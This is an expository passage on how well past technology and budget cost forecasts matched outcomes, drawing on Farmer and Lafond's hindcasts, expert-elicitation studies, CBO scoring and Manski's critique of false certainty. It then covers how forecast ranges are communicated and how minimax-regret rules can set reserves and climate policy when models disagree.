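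## How past cost forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can observe the total damage from one ton of CO₂, so economists can't check an estimate of the social cost of carbon against the outcome. Forecasts of technology prices are easier to check, because companies and statisticians have recorded many of these prices for decades. In hindcasting, researchers fit a model to data from before a past date, forecast prices for the following years and compare the forecasts with the recorded prices.

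A hindcast tests whether central forecasts were close to actual costs and were too high about as often as too low. It also tests whether about 90% of outcomes fell inside the 90% ranges. A forecaster can pass either test and fail the other. A range of $1 to $1,000 will contain almost any price, while a central forecast that is only 10% off can have a range too narrow to include the actual price.

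Testing forecast ranges takes many outcomes. If a forecaster's 90% ranges are accurate, 20 independent forecasts will include at least six misses only about 1% of the time. But six independent forecasts will include at least one miss almost half the time, so one miss in six is only weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

### A price trend tested on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on past data with a rule that uses only the current price and the price five years earlier. If the price fell by 40% over those five years, the rule predicts another 40% fall over the next five. They applied it from every possible starting year and up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

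They assumed that each year's cost changes by a steady trend plus a random shock, and that shocks last. A shortage that raises the price this year also raises the starting point for every later year. With costs on a logarithmic scale, the expected squared error of a forecast is then approximately

E² = K² (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past annual changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which has the same sign every year and so adds up faster. With m = 5, the expected squared error grows from 1.2K² after one year to 30K² after ten and 100K² after twenty. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the data reach back, error in the trend contributes more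 than future shocks.

The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One explanation is that a shock in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a parameter for correlation between shocks. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well, but they chose it to fit those errors. Estimating the parameter from the price series gave about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. The match in size is therefore weaker evidence than the match in how errors grow with the horizon.

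Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to be too high or too low. At longer horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

The choice of technologies probably made the results look better than a forecaster could have expected at the time. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear power. They report that their basic results don't depend on which data they include. Still, in 1970, someone forecasting the cost of a new reactor could not have known that nuclear power would be among the technologies dropped. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

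Farmer and Lafond also used their method to forecast solar panel prices beyond 2013, when they were $0.82 per watt and had been falling by about 10% a year. Their estimates imply a median of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 90% range of about $0.03 to $0.82. They gave a 5% probability to prices being higher in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had been falling for three decades.

### Two laws with nearly the same errors

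Lafond and colleagues repeated the test with experience curves (Wright's law) on 51 of these technologies. When Moore's law gave too high a forecast, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. Its forecasts also used the actual production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would not have. Nagy and colleagues had likewise ranked Wright's law first among six formulas, narrowly ahead of Moore's. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) nevertheless uses Moore's law for its main forecasts, because Wright's law would require a scenario for future production.

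Because the two laws make such similar errors, averaging their forecasts improves accuracy only slightly. By the earlier formula for correlated models, averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the squared error if their errors are independent, but cuts it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The 0.9 is only an illustration, and Lafond and colleagues did not test such averages, but the errors they found suggest that the gain would not be much larger.

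The two laws had similar errors because production usually grew at a steady rate. If that growth slows, their forecasts differ widely, as in the earlier solar example. A long-range ensemble should therefore include both, even though averaging them would hardly have improved past forecasts.

### Experts and models

When a technology is too new to have a price history, forecasters often rely on expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists estimate future costs and give ranges. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that many such forecasts have been inaccurate and seriously overconfident, because outcomes fell outside the experts' ranges too often.

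Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert and model forecasts against the 2019 costs of six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and alkaline and PEM electrolysers. The models were four statistical methods based on either time or cumulative production. For both experts and models, the researchers checked whether the actual cost fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecast.

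The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that some expert ranges did contain the outcome and that the four models did not all perform equally well. The researchers caution against concluding that models are better in most cases, since the test covered few technologies and at most ten years.

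All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For five of the six, the median forecasts were higher than the actual costs. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low and the technologies were independent, five or more would be too high about 11% of the time. Costs in this sector are not independent, which makes such a result more likely to occur by chance. Meng and colleagues think a likely cause is structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. This could have lowered the costs of several technologies at once, so the six results may provide only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

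The researchers also compared experts' and models' forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were generally narrower, which is worrying because their earlier ranges had often missed the actual costs. The models predicted lower costs than the experts for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones.

The direction of these errors varies with the technology and the period, so a forecaster can't correct for them by lowering every estimate. The energy forecasts for 2019 were mostly too high, but the nuclear forecasts of earlier decades were much too low, and Farmer and Lafond's longer hindcasts were slightly too low. Nobody knows in advance which past case a new forecast will resemble.

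### How wind experts revised their forecasts

Two surveys of wind experts show how quickly a long-range forecast can change. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016), in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, reported a 2015 survey of 163 leading specialists. Over the next five years, costs fell far more than they had predicted. In a new survey in 2020, described in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts expected costs to fall another 37% to 49% by 2050, which put their forecasts about 50% below those of 2015.

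If the 2020 cost of wind power is set at 100, the new forecast for 2050 is 51 to 63. If the 50% reduction applies to 2050, the 2015 survey's forecast for that year was about 102 to 126. Wind power in 2020 therefore already cost about the same as that forecast, or less.

Experts had good reason to lower their forecasts after five years of rapid cost decline, but relying on the recent trend would make their forecasts too low if the decline turned out to be temporary. A 2050 estimate that halved in five years needs a wide range, because the size of a past revision gives a rough idea of how much the next one could change the forecast. The same is true of the climate scenarios that central banks revise each year.

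### From single technologies to an energy system

Errors in forecasts of technology costs carry over into cost estimates for whole programmes. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of energy and the economy have underestimated how quickly renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. They replaced the usual cost assumptions with probabilistic forecasts based on price histories for technologies including solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electrolysers. They then calculated the cost of the world's energy system under three scenarios.

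A rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting avoided climate damage. Studies that treated clean energy as a net expense had often assumed higher costs for it, so whether the switch appears to save money can depend on the cost forecasts used.

Way and colleagues call their technology forecasts empirically validated, but their total for the energy system has not been validated because there is no outcome to compare it with yet. If solar panels, batteries and electrolysers all turn out more expensive than expected, the errors will add up. Faster deployment also saves money only if deployment itself lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cumulative production and cost is well established but the causal link is not. The wartime evidence supports a causal link, though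 much of the decline in cost is attributed to time.

*Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, cites studies showing that many projections still overestimate clean energy costs, especially for solar panels and batteries. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that modellers were slow to update their assumptions. However, solar panels and batteries have become cheaper unusually fast, so the errors in their cost forecasts are a poor guide to the errors in forecasts for other technologies.

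### Whether combined forecasts do better

The squared error of an average forecast always equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance among them. Unless the forecasts are identical, their average therefore has a smaller squared error than a forecast picked from them at random would have on average, though it may still do worse than the best of them.

Models A, B and C from the earlier example predicted costs of 24.7, 51.2 and 122.1, which average 66.0 with equal weights. If the actual cost is 60, the average misses by 6, less than any of the three models. If the actual cost is 25, the average misses by 41, while A is nearly exact, B misses by 26 and C misses by 97. A planner who doesn't know which model is best can avoid an error as large as C's by averaging, but gives up A's nearly exact forecast.

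Averaging forecasts barely improves accuracy if all the models err in the same direction. The average of the ten oil models' forecasts for 1986 was about $26 a barrel too high. Judging by the spread of those forecasts, the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single model was about $27, so averaging reduced the error by about a dollar.

The 2019 energy costs pose the same problem. Where the experts' and models' medians were both too high, every weighted average of them was also too high. Both medians were too high for five technologies, and the models were closer for five, so both were true of at least four. For those technologies, giving some weight to the experts would have made the central forecast worse.

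Combining forecasts can improve the ranges more than the central estimate. Suppose one expert predicts a cost of 60 and another 100, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. Their 90% ranges are 44 to 76 and 84 to 116. An equally weighted mixture of the two distributions has a 90% range of 47 to 113. An actual cost of 80 would fall outside both experts' ranges but inside the mixture's, while a cost of 30 would fall outside all three.

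Research on combining forecasts, discussed with the weighting methods, favours simple averages, though most of the evidence comes from forecasts that researchers could check within days, months or a few years. Equal weights succeed mainly because better ones are hard to estimate, and estimating them is even harder for cost forecasts decades ahead. This is a reason to choose equal weights over other weights, but equal weights do not make the models' errors any more independent. A change that affects a whole sector can still push all the errors in the same direction.

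Forecasters can also combine expert judgment with models. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each project has to adapt them. They then used data from past technologies to convert these ratings into learning rates. When they checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, since the experts judged features they could observe instead of guessing future prices. But all three technologies are well studied, and wide ranges make a high overlap easier to achieve.

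### From ten years to fifty

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, but these amount to far fewer independent tests because forecasts from neighbouring years use overlapping data. The number of technologies also shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. The table shows how many have enough data for at least one forecast at each horizon, using the five-year window. The last column applies the formula to solar panels, using all 33 annual price changes and the correlation of 0.63. The 90% range runs from the median forecast divided by the factor shown to the median forecast multiplied by it.

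| Years ahead | Technologies with enough data | Factor for the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 26 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 9 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 5 | 13 |
| 50 | 1 | 44 |

Half of the 53 technologies have enough data to test forecasts ten years ahead. Only transistors, computer memory, aluminium, magnesium and milk have enough for thirty years, and only milk has enough for fifty. Lafond and colleagues note that the milk series measures performance rather than cost.

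The ranges widen so much that they are of little practical use. The top of the solar range is about 11 times the bottom at ten years and almost 2,000 times the bottom at fifty years, when about 60% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend. These ranges assume that the trend stays the same throughout. Farmer and Lafond point out that if the trend changes over time, squared errors can grow even faster than the square of the horizon.

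Some lessons from five- to fifteen-year tests probably apply at thirty years. Experts' ranges that are too narrow for a ten-year forecast are unlikely to be wide enough for a longer one, and models that share errors over ten years may well share them over thirty. The ranking of the two laws is much less likely to hold, because it depends on production continuing to grow steadily. Atouife and Jenkins likewise argue that no single learning model is correct for every technology and question.

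A method that works over twenty years can also give absurd results over fifty. At a decline of 10% a year on the logarithmic scale, the median price of solar panels would fall from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about half a cent in 2063. The glass, metal and silicon alone would probably cost more than that. It is hard to tell from a steady decline where prices will stop falling, so a forecaster looking fifty years ahead has to set a cost floor from the price of materials.

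## Publishing one central figure, a range or the whole set of models

A forecaster can publish only the central figure, add a range to it, publish the combined distribution, or report each model separately. Publishing only the central figure is tempting when the range is as wide as the fifty-year one for solar panels.

### Four ways to report the same projection

The table shows each format for models A, B and C from the earlier example, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

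| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| One central figure | 55 |
| Central figure with a range | 55, with a 90% range of 19 to 139 |
| Combined distribution | A curve with peaks near 25, 51 and 122, or a list of percentiles |
| Separate results by model | A: 25 (17 to 33); B: 51 (34 to 68); C: 122 (82 to 162) |

A reader who sees only the 55 can put it in a budget, add it to other expected costs and later compare it with the bill. But they can't tell how much to hold in reserve, or that the cost has a 34% chance of exceeding 55.

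The range shows that the cost could be two and a half times the central figure, but not which costs inside the range are likely. The chance of a cost within 5 of 25 is about 28%, while the chance of one within 5 of 82 is about 1%.

A reader can use the combined distribution to work out the chance that the cost will exceed any given budget. A budget of 60 has a 28% chance of being too small. A budget holder who wants to be 80% sure of covering the cost needs about 74, and one who wants to be 90% sure needs about 122. These figures depend heavily on the weights. If the forecaster halves C's weight and divides the rest equally between A and B, the budget for 90% certainty falls from 122 to about 76.

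Separate results show where the disagreement between models comes from. Model C assumes that costs will rise, so a reader who sees them fall for several years can start to give that model less weight. Separate results also help in comparing options. Suppose a second programme would cost 10% less than the first under every model. Its 90% range would be 17 to 125, compared with 19 to 139 for the first. These ranges overlap so much that a reader given nothing else might see little difference between the programmes, whereas the separate results show that the second is cheaper under every model. They don't give an expected cost or the chance of an overrun, because calculating either requires weights for the models.

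### Why budgets use one figure

Legislatures vote on sums of money. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the Northwestern University economist Manski (2018) describes how this works in the US Congress. The 1974 act that created the CBO is usually read as requiring the agency to give a single figure, called a score, for a bill's effect on the budget. Both parties use these scores, so members can argue about whether a bill is worth its cost without first agreeing on the cost. If the CBO gave only a range, supporters could quote one end and opponents the other.

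A single figure also lets readers compare options on a common basis. If the CBO scores two bills with a model that overestimates wage growth, the error affects both scores in a similar way and partly cancels out. Critics can also hold a forecaster to a single figure, because the error is clear once the outcome is known, whereas one outcome rarely proves a wide range wrong. CBO (2026) lists studies of its accuracy and comparisons with its previous estimates among its transparency work.

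Forecasters often believe that their clients would accept only a single figure. When Manski presented methods that produce ranges at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that clients need a point estimate. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Manski in 2010 that Congress would be highly displeased if the agency expressed uncertainty in its scores. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* observes that most policymakers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers.

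Manski finds little evidence that people in general cannot cope with uncertainty, since they differ widely in how they deal with it. He accepts that a single figure simplifies decisions and helps people to coordinate, but points out that decisions based on false certainty may be worse. He suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of its distribution. If Congress needs a single score, the agency could use a fixed rule to choose one between the two.

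A treasury that needs one number must still choose which one. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) faces a similar problem when officials want to know whether a product is safe, not how probable its safety is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that scientists can give a plain yes or no once officials define that level. A treasury could likewise decide how much risk of an overrun it accepts. In the example, a treasury that wants 80% certainty of avoiding an overrun would budget 74 instead of the mean of 55.

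### False precision and rival certainties

Manski calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". One form is conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may not be true. His main example is CBO scoring. In 2010, the CBO and Congress's tax committee staff estimated that the Affordable Care Act and a companion act would reduce deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019, and the media largely reported the figure as fact.

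In 2017, the Congressional Budget Office and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that a bill to repeal part of the health law would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. They warned that the responses of insurers, employers and states were hard to predict. They said they had aimed for the middle of the distribution of outcomes, but gave no figures for its width. The economist Alan Auerbach wrote in 1996 that revenue estimates for tax changes are often so uncertain that one could honestly report half or twice the published number.

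False precision can also arise after modellers finish their work. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* describes interviews about a University of Sheffield model that predicted the effects of a minimum price for alcohol. Many interviewees thought the people who used the model's results in the policy debate had often failed to convey the uncertainty. One academic wanted ministers to acknowledge that the predicted number of lives saved was a model estimate, but did not expect them to recite margins of error. The people responsible for presenting the findings knew of the risk of false precision and still found the uncertainty difficult to explain.

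Rival bodies can also publish confident but contradictory conclusions, which Manski calls dueling certitudes. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) examines two American reports from 2025. The Department of Energy commissioned the first from five scientists known for contrarian views, who concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed and that very aggressive climate policies could do more harm than good. Two months later, a committee of the National Academies concluded that the evidence that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare had grown stronger since 2009. It cited no contrarian research and did not discuss the cost of reducing emissions, while the five scientists emphasised that cost and played down the damage from warming. As a result, readers cannot use either report to weigh the costs of a particular policy against its benefits.

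Both reports consist mostly of verbal argument, so they are only an indirect example of what happens when rival bodies publish cost figures. Manski's even-handed criticism is also open to dispute, because the National Academies' committee had to answer a yes-or-no question about whether emissions endanger the public. Confidence in that answer can be justified even if the amount of damage is very uncertain.

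The department's authors did explain how policy depends on climate sensitivity. They say a value above 4.5°C strengthens the case for immediate, aggressive emissions controls. The traditional value of 3°C justifies some action, mostly later this century, and a value below 2°C justifies none. The climate models they cite range from 1.8°C to 5.7°C, so the models span all three cases. Reporting the best policy under each model would have shown this disagreement.

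### Objections to publishing every model

Climate scientists usually average their models' forecasts into one, partly because they believe that policymakers require a single forecast. Manski sees no compelling reason to weight the models equally, and quotes an IPCC report that acknowledges there is no universal, robust method of weighting. Instead of averaging the forecasts, he would keep them all and choose a policy by minimax regret, a rule that needs no weights.

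Publishing the models separately makes it easy for readers to choose the one they like. In the example, a minister who wants the programme can quote model A's 25 and an opponent can quote model C's 122, with both citing the same official document. Publishing weights makes this harder, because anyone who quotes one model then has to explain why the forecaster was wrong to give weight to the others.

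Ranges can also be too wide to use. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a method for calculating the largest error that missing survey answers could cause. He later judged the calculated errors too large to be useful, according to Manski (2026) in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*.

If 80% of hospitals answer a survey and 60% of those are over budget, the share among all hospitals could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on the hospitals that did not answer. Assuming that they resemble the hospitals that did answer gives exactly 60%, but nothing in the survey supports that assumption. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He thinks that researchers with a wide range should accept that they can't draw the stronger conclusion they would like.

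This is honest, but a planner still has to act. The forecaster can help by showing how much each assumption narrows the range. In the example, a reader willing to rule out rising costs can drop model C, which changes the 90% range from 19–139 to 18–64. The reader can then decide whether the narrower range is worth the extra assumption.

Readers may also mistake the spread of the models' central results for a range that almost certainly contains the cost. The central results of A, B and C run from 25 to 122. Even if the models and weights are right, the chance that the cost falls in that range is only about 70%, because it can be lower than A's central result or higher than C's. If all three models share a mistake, the chance could be much lower.

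A long list of models and caveats can leave a policymaker no better informed. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* recommends that scientists work out which uncertainties matter for the decision and which options perform well despite them. For a cost forecaster, this means reporting the model structures that would change the decision and putting minor variants in an appendix.

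### What official forecasters publish

The Medicare Trustees' *2026 Annual Report of the Boards of Trustees* (2026) projects 75 years of costs for Medicare, the American health programme for older and disabled people. Its headline figures use an "intermediate" set of assumptions, which the Trustees call their best estimate. Under these assumptions, Medicare's cost rises from 3.9% of GDP in 2025 to 6.5% in 2050 and later levels off at around 7.5%. The Trustees also prepare low-cost and high-cost projections, which use the same model and change only its economic, demographic and cost-growth parameters.

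An "illustrative alternative" raises the projected cost in 2100 to 9.8% of GDP by assuming a change in policy, with Congress eventually letting payments to doctors and other providers rise faster than under current law. Current law raises doctors' payment rates by at most 0.75% a year, although the Trustees expect doctors' costs to grow by 2.05% a year.

The Trustees discuss structural uncertainty only in words. They write that nobody knows whether future medical advances will raise or lower costs. They also mention a debate about why the gap between growth in health spending and growth in the economy has narrowed. The cause may be temporary, such as the economic cycle, or a lasting change in the health sector. These explanations could lead to different models, but the Trustees use a single assumption, that the gap will continue to narrow.

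A reader can easily turn such scenarios into a range. CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Medicare Trustees' Report* (2026), by a Washington budget watchdog, gives the 75-year shortfall in Medicare's hospital fund as "0.56% to 1.38% of payroll". The lower figure is the share of taxable payroll under current law, and the higher figure is the share under the illustrative alternative. Both use the intermediate economic assumptions, so the range reflects a difference in law, though it could be mistaken for a margin of error.

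The CBO's long-term outlook centres on a single path for federal debt under current law. For the latest edition, the agency published the data in place of the usual report and its discussion, according to CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy*. In earlier years, the CBO also published alternative scenarios that changed parameters such as productivity growth and interest rates. Auerbach and Gale note that long-term budget projections are particularly sensitive to interest rates. Policy can also change the central figure quickly. By the end of July 2026, changes in trade policy had added $0.9 trillion to the deficits the CBO projected in February for 2027–2036.

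Britain's OBR also publishes a baseline with alternative scenarios. Its pension scenarios change the assumed policy. Its health scenario that excludes cost pressures other than ageing comes closer to changing the model's structure, although it could also reflect government restraint.

The Bank of England long published its forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands represent probabilities and widen with time. In 2018, Manski suggested them as a possible model for the CBO. In an April 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping them. He argued that the charts had weak conceptual foundations and conveyed little that the Bank could not explain more directly, and he proposed alternative scenarios instead. The width of the bands drew on past forecast errors and the judgement of the Bank's policy committee, so it could allow for errors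 in structure, but the charts did not show any rival explanation.

In late 2024, the Bank set out three cases for how inflation might persist. In the first, inflation faded as earlier price shocks passed. In the second, it faded only after a period of weak demand. In the third, firms and workers had permanently changed how they set prices and wages. Of the practices described here, this comes closest to reporting structural uncertainty, though the Bank looks only about three years ahead.

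### How readers respond to a range

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that the effect depends on how they admit it. In four online experiments, 4,249 participants read short texts containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the central figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

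The table gives the pooled effects in standard deviations, compared with the central figure alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Central figure with a range | Central figure with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

In one experiment, giving a range without a central figure significantly reduced trust in the number, but giving both did not. In another, which used migration statistics, participants' attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they responded to the uncertainty. The team also tested an article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations,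 but had no significant effect on trust.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26 points. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source.

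A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to forecasting because some participants saw a projection that combined four models. It predicted 591 deaths a day in the following week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The researchers also tested a current estimate of deaths. Across both figures, adding the range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, while a verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.25 standard deviations. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which giving future COVID-19 deaths as a range reduced people's general trust in scientists.

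Ranges may do little harm partly because readers take little notice of them. Participants who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 rated the projection as no more uncertain than those who saw only 591 did. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers might therefore react much the same way to a cost range of 50 to 60 as to one of 19 to 139, unless the forecaster explains what the width means for the budget.

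Both teams measured trust rather than choices, so their results do not show whether a range helps people make better decisions. Their participants were members of the public reading about current or near-term statistics. Budget officials comparing several models of costs decades ahead may respond differently.

### The minimum for an honest report

A long-range cost report should contain at least these six items:

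1. A central figure, with a label that identifies it as the mean, median or most likely value, and the policy it assumes.
2. A numerical range with a stated probability, and a list of the kinds of uncertainty it includes. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* advises against replacing probabilities with words such as "likely". It recommends phrases such as "90% certain", which make clear that the figure is an expert judgement and not a measured frequency.
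3. The result of each structurally different model, and the main assumption that sets the model apart.
4. The weights, the reasons for them, and the result under at least one other defensible set. Without defensible weights, the report should leave out the combined figures.
5. The previous edition's figure for the same year, and the reason for any change.
6. Important possibilities that none of the models covers.

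For the first edition of a projection based on models A, B and C, one paragraph is enough:

> The expected (mean) cost in twenty years is 55 under current policy. The forecasters are 90% certain that the cost will be between 19 and 139, allowing for uncertainty about the models and their parameters. Most of the range comes from differences between three models. The cost falls to about 25 if it declines steadily with time, falls to about 51 if it declines with production, and rises to about 122 if it grows by 1% a year. The forecasters consider falling costs more likely and gave the rising-cost model a weight of one-fifth. Halving that weight would lower the expected cost to 46. None of the models allows for a shortage of materials.

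## Making decisions when the models disagree

Sometimes a budget holder can ignore the disagreement between models and simply set aside the mean. Suppose that a programme will cost 25, 51 or 122, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. These are the rounded results of models A, B and C, without the spread inside each model, and their mean is 54.8. If a reserve that is too large does as much harm as one that is too small by the same amount, and the harm grows with the square of the error, the expected loss from a reserve of R is

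σ² + (R − μ)²

where μ is the mean cost and σ² its variance. The budget holder can't change σ², so the best reserve is the mean, however far apart the models are. The mean is also enough for a treasury that pays for hundreds of unrelated programmes, since overruns on some roughly cancel out savings on others.

Losses on a single large programme rarely follow this pattern. Leftover money usually goes back to the treasury, but a shortfall can stop construction halfway. Thresholds matter too. If a government will cancel the programme once it costs more than 100, the chance of cancellation is 20%, even though the mean cost is only 54.8. A planner who can't recover money after spending it may also do better to wait for more evidence.

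### Choosing a reserve

Suppose each unit of unused reserve costs 0.3, because the money could have been useful elsewhere, and each unit of shortfall costs 1. The table compares four reserves.

| Reserve | Loss if the cost is 25 | Loss if the cost is 51 | Loss if the cost is 122 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 7.8 | 0 | 71 | 17.3 |
| 54.8 (the mean) | 8.9 | 1.1 | 67.2 | 17.5 |
| 99.6 | 22.4 | 14.6 | 22.4 | 19.3 |
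| 122 | 29.1 | 21.3 | 0 | 20.2 |

A reserve of 51 has the lowest expected loss. Adding a unit to the reserve is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it exceeds 0.3/1.3, or 23%. That chance is 60% between 25 and 51, but 20% above 51. Raising C's weight from 20% to just over 23% would move the best reserve from 51 to 122. The jump is this large because the example treats each model's result as exact. If the forecaster includes the spread inside each model, the best reserve under the original weights is about 65.

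A budget holder who doesn't trust the weights can instead use minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the extra loss from a choice, compared with the best choice for the cost that actually occurs. In this example, a reserve equal to the cost loses nothing, so regret equals loss. For a reserve R between 25 and 122, regret is 0.3 × (R − 25) if the cost is 25, and 122 − R if the cost is 122. These are equal, at about 22, when R is about 99.6. Any other reserve has a larger regret at one of these two costs.

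The budget holder therefore sets aside almost twice as much as the weights would suggest. If the weights are right, this raises the expected loss by about 2, from 17.3 to 19.3. The larger reserve also cuts the largest possible loss from 71 to 22. The increase in expected loss is small here because C's weight is already close to 23%. If C's weight were 5%, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the increase would be about 11.

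Preparing for the worst case is a different rule, which minimises the largest loss instead of the largest regret. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* notes that people sometimes confuse the two, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. The reserve is one of those cases because its loss and regret are equal.

### Partial identification and climate models

Minimax regret is most useful when more data of the same kind could not show which model is right. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and defensible assumptions narrow the answer to a set of values but not to a single one.

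For example, experience could explain any share of the fall in solar prices discussed earlier, from none to all of it, and more years of steady growth in production would not narrow that range. If that growth slows, the price could end up anywhere between the forecasts of Moore's and Wright's laws.

The economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to choose between equally well-supported hypotheses by criteria such as simplicity. Manski objects that, as far as he knows, philosophers of science have not asked whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) also reject averaging the models. They argue that a government can reach the one decision it has to make without relying on a single forecast.

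They showed this with six climate models, reducing each to a single number, the warming caused by a trillion tonnes of carbon. For each model, they calculated the emissions path that minimized the combined cost of emission cuts and climate damage. They then calculated what each path would cost if one of the other models were right. The table shows the worst result for each path.

| Path designed for | Warming per trillion tonnes of carbon | Largest regret | True model in that case | Excess over the lowest possible cost |
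|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL | 1.57°C | 0.066 | MIROC | 12% |
| BCC | 1.86°C | 0.027 | MIROC | 5% |
| FIO | 1.94°C | 0.021 | MIROC | 4% |
| Hadley | 2.29°C | 0.034 | GFDL | 12% |
| IPSL | 2.36°C | 0.041 | GFDL | 14% |
| MIROC | 2.44°C | 0.049 | GFDL | 17% |

The rule selects the path designed for FIO, a model near the middle of the range. Whichever of the six models is right, this path costs at most about 4% more than the best one. A government that prepared for the worst by using MIROC could pay 17% more than necessary. In their February 2021 draft, Manski and colleagues give the smallest maximum regret as 0.017 instead of 0.021, apparently because they took the largest regret for each true model instead of for each path.

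In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) combined six climate models with seven possible discount rates, from 1% to 7%. They compared 43 policies: the best path for each of the 42 combinations, and a policy of no emission cuts. They repeated the comparison under nine sets of assumptions about the costs of emission cuts and climate damage. In all nine, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was a path designed for a 2% discount rate, and in seven that path kept peak warming below 2°C.

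The low rate probably reflects how expensive mistakes become when the future counts for more. In one setting, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the present value of future world output at a discount rate of 5%, compared with 0.51% under the best policy. At a rate of 1%, the figures are 42% and 3.5%. DeCanio and colleagues also think the rule could help people with different values to agree, because it limits how far the policy falls short of what any of them considers best. But adding up losses this way assumes that a loss discounted at 1% is comparable with one discounted at 7%, which someone who favours the higher rate may not accept.

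### Dependence on the extreme models

Minimax regret needs no weights, but the forecaster still has to decide which models to include, and the most extreme ones largely determine the result. In the climate example, each path's regret is largest when either GFDL or MIROC is right. If Manski and colleagues had left out GFDL, which predicts the least warming, the rule would have selected the Hadley path, which has larger emission cuts.

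The reserve is even more sensitive to which models are included. Adding a fourth model with a cost of 200 would raise the minimax-regret reserve from 99.6 to about 160, however implausible that model is. A forecaster who gave it a weight of 1% and minimised expected loss would still choose a reserve of 51. Dropping model C would lower the minimax-regret reserve to 45. A critic could fairly say that forecasters using this rule would argue about which models to include instead of how to weight them.

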